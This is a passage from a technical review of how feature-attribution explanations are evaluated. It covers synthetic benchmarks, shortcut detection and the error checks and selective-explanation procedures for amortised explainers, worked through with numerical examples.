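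The ranking of methods changed with the task. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which learn the pattern of the signal, did well on the linear task but worse on most non-linear ones, especially when the shapes moved. However, they were the best methods on the XOR task, where both shapes appear in fixed positions and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. With smoothed backgrounds, an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the target model beat nearly all the attribution methods on the XOR task and the task with moving shapes.

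These scores do not measure faithfulness directly. Smoothed noise correlates the background pixels near a shape with the pixels under it, so a classifier can use the nearby pixels to estimate the background and subtract it. Clark and colleagues call such pixels suppressors and count any credit to them as an error, because they have no statistical association with the class. But suppose one feature contains signal plus background, another contains only background, and the target model outputs the first minus the second. With a zero baseline, the second feature's Shapley value is minus its own value, so a faithful attribution has to credit it.

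The classifiers in *XAI-TRIS* probably used suppressors. On the linear task, logistic regression reached 100% accuracy with a smoothed background, but only 89.7% with white noise, even though the signal was stronger. Clark and colleagues defend their standard by arguing that users often expect an explanation to identify features truly related to the outcome. That standard is reasonable for a tool for studying data, but it doesn't measure whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

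*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) judges explanations against the target model's behaviour. It uses rendered images of 50 artificial bird species with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, and measures a part's importance by removing it and recording the change in the model's output. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not make an image out-of-distribution for the target model. The test images come from the same renderer as the training images, and none of the methods tested is an amortised explainer. RISE, which masks random regions, and input×gradient swapped places in the ranking when the researchers changed the target model's architecture, even though the task stayed the same.

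Several combinations of parts can be enough to identify a species in *FunnyBirds*, so its images contain redundant cues, as natural images do. This redundancy weakens its measure of importance. If the beak and the tail each identify the bird, removing either one alone may change nothing, and both appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the *FunnyBirds* test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend the approach to tables, time series and black-and-white images. They clearly distinguish what is true of the data from what is true of the model, but they still remove one component at a time, so the same problem can arise.

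The ranking of evaluation metrics can also change from one dataset to another. Domeniconi and colleagues proposed ARCC, which combines ROAD with measures of an attribution map's size and consistency. ARCC correlated best with the ground truth on their images of simple shapes, but it did no better than ROAD alone on *FunnyBirds*.

### Transformers with planted circuits

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) controls the target model's mechanism instead of its inputs. It contains 86 small transformers, each trained to compute its answer with a chosen circuit, meaning a chosen set of attention heads and feed-forward layers. During training, the researchers copy activations from one input into the transformer's run on another. The transformer has to respond as the chosen circuit would, and its output must not change when activations are copied into parts outside the circuit.

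Gupta and colleagues used *InterpBench* to compare methods that search for circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections, and subnetwork probing, which learns a mask by gradient descent, had performed about equally well on a few earlier tasks. On 16 *InterpBench* models, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). However, Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in these models, perhaps because they had trained the models until they performed perfectly on the validation data. Such small gradients would handicap subnetwork probing, but ordinary transformers may not have them.

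The training and validation inputs come from the same random sampling, and the ground truth depends on that distribution. Gupta and colleagues note that the parts outside the circuit are constant on the task's inputs, but not necessarily on others. A researcher would therefore have to recheck the circuit on out-of-distribution inputs before testing an explainer on them.

### The case for simple tasks

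On most real tasks nobody knows the true attribution, so simple tasks may be the only ones on which researchers can score faithfulness directly. Gupta and colleagues add that a method that cannot find the circuits in their small models will not give faithful results on the largest language models. On this view, a simple task can rule a method out but provides little evidence that the method will be faithful on real tasks.

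A failure on a synthetic task refutes the claim that a method is faithful in general, but whether it also predicts failure on a real task depends on its cause. Erasure search fails on star graphs because it drops redundant evidence, which is common in natural text, so the failure should carry over. If subnetwork probing failed on *InterpBench* because of unusually small gradients, it may still work on an ordinary network. PatternNet did worse with moving shapes than with fixed ones, yet it led on the XOR task, so failing one non-linear task did not predict failure on another. Clark and colleagues warn that a benchmark like theirs could lead people to reject a method that is fit for its purpose.

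Passing a simple synthetic task is still informative. GraphMask's result on star graphs shows that a learned mask need not suffer from hindsight bias, and failure there would have been a good reason to abandon the method. Hesse and colleagues argue that their findings appear to translate well to real data, since several agree with earlier results on natural images. However, they found that taking absolute values of integrated gradients slightly lowered its score, contrary to earlier pixel-level findings. They recommend testing new methods on both controlled data and natural images.

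### A graded series of tasks

Researchers can address the objection that star graphs are too simple by increasing the difficulty in steps. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the *XAI-TRIS* images together with artificial lesions on brain scans, where the shapes are more irregular and the backgrounds are anatomical. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) generates tables in which researchers can independently vary the correlation between features and the strength of their interactions. If a method begins to fail as one of these increases, the cause is much clearer than after a failure on real data.

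But if researchers retrain the explainer at every level, the series measures only how hard each level is to learn. To measure the effect of unfamiliar inputs, they have to train it at one level and test it at others. The target model $x_1 + x_2$ from the earlier example shows the difference. Suppose both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the explainer was trained on data where their correlation is 0.99. The table gives the expected squared error of two explainers that fit such data well. One swaps the two features' scores, and the other gives both features the average of the two scores.

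| Correlation in the test data | Swapped scores | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 |

An explainer that always returned zeros would have an error of 2. The swapped explainer does far better than this at a correlation of 0.99, but on uncorrelated features its error is twice that of the all-zeros explainer. An explainer retrained on uncorrelated data would easily learn the right scores, so a series of tests that retrained the explainer at each correlation level would never reveal the problem.

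The ground truth also tends to become less certain as tasks become more realistic. *AGOP-IxG* computes its reference attributions from the rule that generated the data. The networks classified about 92% of the test rows correctly when the rule was linear, but only about 84% when features interacted. The benchmark evaluates only correctly classified rows, but the network may have classified some of those correctly without following the rule.

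Testing on a graded series of synthetic tasks cannot show which level a real task corresponds to, or whether the real task differs in a way that the series doesn't vary. ExplainerPFN was trained on a wide variety of synthetic tables, but its accuracy still varied greatly between real tables.

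## What wrong attributions cost and how to catch them

People use feature attributions to audit decisions, trace errors and find shortcuts. A shortcut, or spurious cue, is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, such as a hospital's tag on its X-rays. These uses often involve inputs that are rare in ordinary data, where training constrains an amortised explainer least. For example, an applicant who contests a refusal may have an unusual record, and a developer who suspects that a model relies on the tag will look for X-rays on which the tag doesn't match the diagnosis it usually accompanies.

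Ordinary test data may contain few such X-rays. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that validation and test splits often have the same spurious correlations as the training data, so a model that relies on a shortcut keeps scoring well. An explainer trained on the same data has few examples of the tag without the disease, as with the two features that always move together, so training barely constrains its attribution scores on the X-rays that would show whether the model relies on the tag.

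The same study describes SpRAy, an audit method that clusters the attribution maps of many images to reveal a model's different decision strategies. If an amortised explainer returns ordinary-looking maps for images with a rare cue, those images form no separate cluster for the auditor to inspect.

### Whether attributions reveal unknown shortcuts

Attributions can also mislead when no learned explainer is involved. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built image classifiers with known shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They classed a model as spurious if adding the cue to images of other classes switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

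They tested four gradient-based attribution methods, all computed directly, and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where a similarity of 1 means identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81. The normal model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61, although they should not have highlighted the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

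A user who doesn't know about the tag may only look at X-rays without it. On these X-rays, three of the four methods gave maps for the spurious and normal models with a similarity below 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues class as weak. The maps therefore differed between the models, but a user with only one model can't make that comparison.

They also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants learned in advance that the model might use spurious cues. The table gives the median answers. SmoothGrad is an attribution method, TCAV measures how much a model depends on concepts that the user defines, and influence functions rank the training images that most affected a prediction.

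| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad was of some use: it lowered the median for the spurious model by one point compared with no explanation, to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only the participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general pessimism, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explainer at this task.

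More recent evidence suggests that attribution maps respond to whatever stands out in an image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test images whichever version the model had trained on. The watermark's presence explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the methods gave to the watermark's area, while its association with the class in the training data explained at most 3%.

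This does not prove the maps were unfaithful. The models trained without watermarks were slightly less accurate on watermarked images, so the watermark did affect their outputs. But a developer who took a highlighted watermark as evidence of a learned shortcut would often be wrong.

Attribution can also miss a shortcut when the cue is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and then mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM, a common attribution method, could not highlight the missing patch, but tracing the prediction back to training images revealed the cause.

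According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), finding shortcuts with standard attribution tools remains difficult, especially when the shortcuts are complex. The survey also describes a successful case, in which radiologists used attribution maps to judge whether a model relied on arrows, side markers and image borders in lung scans. They knew which of the highlighted regions were irrelevant to the disease.

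Some recent work tests attributions by acting on them. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), practitioners debug a model first with attributions alone and then with a tool that changes the model's components and shows the effect on its predictions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) intervenes on the image regions that attributions highlight to see whether the model's performance changes. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) instead measures how attributions affect users. Analysts review cases with different versions of Shapley values or with no explanation, so the experiment can detect explanations that raise confidence without improving decisions.

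### Which harm comes from amortisation

Adebayo's group and the watermark experiment tested only methods that compute attributions directly, so the failures they found are not due to amortisation. An amortised explainer that learned to imitate such a method accurately would reproduce them. Amortisation adds a separate error, the difference between the explainer's output and the directly computed attribution for the same input.

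In the arrears example, suppose a programming mistake makes the target model add 10 instead of 1 for each month after the first. Direct computation credits the second month with 10, which a developer would notice. The amortised explainer gives it zero, so the developer would conclude that arrears played no part and look for the mistake elsewhere.

Sarpong and Commey describe a test design by Bastings and others that could measure how often this happens. Researchers insert a known shortcut word into training texts, verify that the classifier uses it and check whether attributions rank the word near the top. To isolate the effect of amortisation, they could train one explainer on texts with the word and another on texts without it, then compare both with a direct method. If only the second explainer misses the word, the cause is its training data. If the direct method misses it too, a better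 explainer would not help. The test would not show how experts act on a wrong attribution at work, and Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations with experts on deployed tasks remain rare.

### Disagreement among retrained explainers

Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose two scores for predicting when an amortised explanation will be poor. The one they call deep uncertainty requires training the explainer $k$ times with different random seeds and measuring how much the copies disagree:

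$$s_{\text{deep}}(x) = \frac{1}{dk} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}\bigl(g^{1}(x)_i, \dots, g^{k}(x)_i\bigr).$$

Here $g^{j}(x)_i$ is the attribution that copy $j$ gives to feature $i$. The factor $1/k$ changes the scale of the overall score but not how it ranks inputs. With 20 copies, the overall score distinguished better explanations from worse ones on held-out data from the explainer's own dataset.

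Comparing copies of an explainer does not reveal an error they all share. In the arrears example, the only linear explainer that fits the training data returns $(x_1, 0)$, so all 20 copies return $(0.5, 0)$ for the applicant with two months of arrears. Their variance is 0 even though their error is 10. More flexible explainers might disagree outside the training square, but they are not guaranteed to.

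When the two features always move together, disagreement between the copies can reflect their starting weights rather than the size of the error. Gradient descent updates the two weights behind each score equally, so any initial difference between them remains. If the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the copies' scores at $(3, 1)$ vary around $(2, 2)$ with a variance of only 0.02. The Shapley values are $(3, 1)$, so the squared error of each score is about 1. A wider spread of starting weights would increase the disagreement without moving the average scores closer to the Shapley values.

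### A learned error predictor

The alternative score comes from a small network $s$ that learns to predict the explainer's error. Training minimises

$$\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}} \bigl( s(x) - \ell(g(x), \tilde\phi(x)) \bigr)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the mean squared difference between two attributions and $\tilde\phi(x)$ is a sampled estimate of the Shapley values. On the two text datasets, this predictor sorted inputs almost as well as an oracle that knew the true errors.

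The predictor trains on the same inputs as the explainer, so it is also unreliable on inputs unlike them. In the arrears example, the explainer's error is zero on every training input. A predictor that always outputs zero fits these data perfectly, and it would also predict zero error for the explanation given to the applicant with two months of arrears.

Two further problems affect even familiar inputs. The squared difference between the explainer's output and a fresh sampled estimate is on average the explainer's squared error plus the variance of the estimate, so a high predicted error may only mean that the estimate is noisy for that input. If the predictor instead reuses the labels from the explainer's training, an explainer that memorised those labels would appear to make no errors.

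### Checking the total before correcting it

The scores should add up to the target model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline. Checking this takes almost no extra computation, because the user normally already has the prediction and can store the baseline's output. For the applicant with two months of arrears, the scores add up to 0.5 instead of 10.5, so the check would reveal the error.

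The user has to run this check before any even-spread correction, because the correction removes the discrepancy that serves as the warning. The total must also come from the target model, since a surrogate may have the same gap in its training data as the explainer.

A discrepancy gives a lower bound on the error. If the total is off by $\Delta$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies

$$\lVert g(x) - \phi(x) \rVert \ge \frac{|\Delta|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

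With a discrepancy of 10 and two features, the error is at least 7.1. The bound weakens as the number of features grows. For an image with 196 patches, a discrepancy of 0.14 means only that the error is at least 0.01. Attributions can also be wrong when the discrepancy is zero. The swapped attributions at $(3, 1)$ pass the check because they have the correct total of 4.

### Running the masked input again

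For a mask-learning explainer, running the target model on the kept features tests only whether those features suffice for the prediction. The result is hard to interpret if the masked input is unfamiliar to the target model. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measures this problem in three ways. Kernel density estimation gives the likelihood of a single masked series under the original data. KL divergence and maximum mean discrepancy compare the whole set of masked series with the original set.

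Only the likelihood can be used to check a single contested decision, but a low value is ambiguous if the series was already unusual before masking. Comparing the likelihood before and after masking would show how much the mask lowered it, although neither value indicates whether the target model used the features that the mask removed.

### Fresh reference attributions

The most direct check is to recompute the attribution with a method that queries the target model on that input. This catches the wrong attributions in both worked examples, since four evaluations of the target model are enough to compute the exact Shapley values in each.

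With more features, the reference is noisy, and a difference from the explainer's output may be the reference's fault. Two independent, unbiased estimates $r$ and $r'$ solve this problem, because their errors cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g - r)\cdot(g - r')\bigr] = \lVert g - \phi \rVert^2 .$$

For the loan applicant from the start, the false scores 0.15, 0.10 and 0.15 have a squared error of 0.045. The two orderings of income and payment history give the estimates $(0.10, 0.30, 0)$ and $(0.20, 0.20, 0)$. If the two estimates use different orderings, the product is 0.040. If both use the same ordering, it is 0.065 for the first ordering and 0.035 for the second. The average over the four equally likely combinations is exactly the squared error, 0.045. A single product can be far off when there are many features, so this formula is most useful for estimating the average error over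 a group of similar inputs.

Precise references for text take a lot of computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 8,192 evaluations per text and needed 20 hours on one A100 graphics processor for 4,000 Yelp reviews, or 18 seconds per review. At that speed, a rougher reference for a 100-token review, computed from 12 random orderings (1,201 evaluations), would take under three seconds.

Random spot checks can still miss rare failures. If the explainer fails on a type of input that makes up one in 1,000 reviews, an auditor needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such input. At 18 seconds each, those checks take 15 hours. The auditor would use that time better by checking decisions that someone contests or that look unusual.

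A fresh reference also depends on the slow method's choice of baseline and has the same problem with masked inputs. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) argues that any attribution built from synthetic or out-of-distribution instances describes the model where its behaviour is irrelevant. By this criterion, most references based on masking are invalid, however many samples they use. But the paper's definition assumes that the input being explained comes from the model's operational data distribution, so it offers no alternative standard for an applicant outside that distribution. A reference with a stated baseline at least shows how the target model responded to particular changes in that applicant's input.

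### Selective Explanations as a procedure

Monteiro Paes and colleagues combine an uncertainty score with a slower method in a procedure that they call selective explanations. It has five steps:

1. Train the amortised explainer on one part of the data, and fit either deep uncertainty or the error predictor on the same part.
2. Choose the coverage $c$, the fraction of inputs that will receive the amortised explanation unchanged.
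3. Compute the uncertainty score for a separate calibration set, and set the threshold to the lowest value that at least a fraction $c$ of these inputs do not exceed.
4. Group the calibration inputs into bins by score, and choose a mixing weight $w$ for each bin.
5. For a new input whose score is above the threshold, compute a sampled (Monte Carlo) attribution $r$ and return the mix $w\,g + (1-w)\,r$, using the weight for its bin.

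The weight should minimise the distance to the Shapley values, which are too expensive to compute for every calibration input. The procedure therefore uses another sampled attribution $r'$ in their place. Summing over the inputs in a bin, the best weight is

$$w = \frac{\sum (r - r')\cdot(r - g)}{\sum \lVert g - r \rVert^2}.$$

If the two sampled attributions are independent and unbiased, this weight has a simple interpretation. Let $e$ be the explainer's average squared error in the bin and $v$ the average squared error of $r$, which is pure noise. With enough calibration data, the weight approaches

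$$w = \frac{v}{v + e},$$

and the mix has an average error of $ve/(v+e)$, lower than either $v$ or $e$. If both errors are 0.10, for example, the weight is one half and the mix has an error of 0.05. The amortised explanation is therefore worth keeping even when it is no better than the sampled one.

In the experiments, the sampled attributions had a larger error than the amortised ones on two of the four datasets. Replacing flagged explanations with sampled ones therefore made the results worse, while mixing the two improved them. On Yelp, mixing them for only 20% of the reviews raised the rank correlation with the reference from 0.2 to more than 0.3.

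At 50% coverage, the unflagged explanations are the half with the lower predicted error. On Adult, for example, their error was 0.003, compared with an average of 0.014. This difference shows how well the score sorts inputs, but it does not measure the effect of mixing, because the calculation left out the flagged half.

Coverage, $c$, also determines how much computation the explanations take. If a sampled attribution takes $n$ evaluations and the amortised explanation counts as one, the average is $1 + (1-c)\,n$ evaluations per explanation. For a 100-token review and 12 orderings, $n$ is 1,200, so 50% coverage takes about 600 evaluations on average. To keep the average to 100, a user has to raise coverage to at least 92%, so at most 8% of reviews receive a sampled attribution.

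### Calibration on familiar data

The threshold is a quantile of the scores on the calibration set, so it flags the intended share of new inputs only if they resemble the calibration inputs. Formally, they must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) gives an interval that contains a feature's Shapley value for a new input with a chosen probability. Its proof also relies on exchangeability, which follows from the assumption that all the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. If a bank calibrates on last year's customers and a recession follows, exchangeability no longer holds.

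The procedure can then fail by using much more compute, because nothing limits the share of new inputs that score above the threshold. It may also return the amortised explanation unchanged when the error is high but the score is low, as both scores were for the applicant with two months of arrears.

Even flagging the applicant might not be enough, because the mixing weight also comes from familiar data. Suppose the explainer was accurate on the calibration inputs, and the relevant bin gives the amortised attribution a weight of 0.9. A single ordering of the two features gives the exact attribution $(0.5, 10)$. Mixing it with the amortised $(0.5, 0)$ yields $(0.5, 1)$, which loses nine tenths of the effect that the direct computation found.

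Setting the weight to zero and using the sampled attribution alone would therefore be safer for an input that is clearly unlike the calibration data. Recalibrating the weights on new inputs would also work if there are enough of them and later inputs are similar.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs before explaining them

Another option is to test whether an input is out-of-distribution before running the explainer. The test has to compare the input with the explainer's training data, which may be much narrower than the target model's. It also has to consider combinations of features. If two features are always equal in the training data, $(3, 1)$ lies far from that data even though each value is ordinary on its own.

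A detector measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is different from the explainer's error. In the arrears example, a detector would flag the input $(2, 0.5)$ because it lies outside the training square, even though the explainer returns the correct attribution, $(2, 0)$. But many of the poor explanations that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found were for inputs from the explainer's own dataset, and a detector should not flag those inputs.

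Attributions can reveal a shift in a whole dataset. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) computes SHAP or LIME attributions for old and new data and trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds, the target model is treating the new data differently.

Replacing SHAP with an amortised explainer to save time could stop this test from working. For 1,000 new applicants with two months of arrears, computing SHAP directly gives the second feature a score of 10, so the classifier separates them from earlier applicants. The amortised attributions are $(x_1, 0)$, as they were for everyone in the training data, so the classifier cannot separate the two groups.

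### Retraining or direct computation

Retraining the explainer on shifted inputs removes the cause of the problem for those inputs. This requires access to the target model and examples of the new inputs, but not their true outcomes. Covert and colleagues showed that the attribution labels used for training can be noisy as long as they are unbiased. FastSHAP needs no attribution labels, so it can be retrained with just the target model and the new inputs.

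Rare shifted inputs need extra weight in the new training set, or they will again contribute almost nothing to the loss. Pan and colleagues suggest training the explainer together with the target model, so that both cover the same domain. An outside auditor cannot do this, and it does not help with inputs unlike anything in either training set.

Retraining does not always make explanations more faithful. Lim and colleagues compared several ways of updating their sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Retraining from scratch on the new text and fine-tuning, which takes less compute, each raised comprehensiveness in 10 of 12 settings. But for the GPT-2 Small transcoder on prompts that induce false answers, fine-tuning lowered comprehensiveness from 0.74 to 0.58, and retraining lowered it to 0.53. Fine-tuning did this even though the explainer's reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions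 much less than before. A better value on the training objective is therefore not enough to show that an update has worked, and an attribution explainer also needs fresh references from the new inputs after retraining.

The choice between retraining and direct computation depends largely on how many similar inputs will follow. Labelling 2,000 new reviews with 12 orderings each takes the same computation as explaining them directly with the same method, so retraining saves computation only if many more reviews of the same kind arrive. The retrained explainer may also give more accurate explanations than the sampled labels.

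For a stream of predictions, using a detector to select which ones a direct method explains can save computing time. Pan and colleagues timed explanations of 1,000 image classifications. Two amortised explainers took 7 and 12 seconds, while three direct methods took 260 to 313 seconds with 100 evaluations per image. Sending 2% of the images to a direct method would add about six seconds, although 100 evaluations give only rough attributions for 196 patches.

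An audit of a few hundred contested decisions may not need an amortised explainer. Computing precise reference attributions for 500 reviews, at 18 seconds each, would take two and a half hours.
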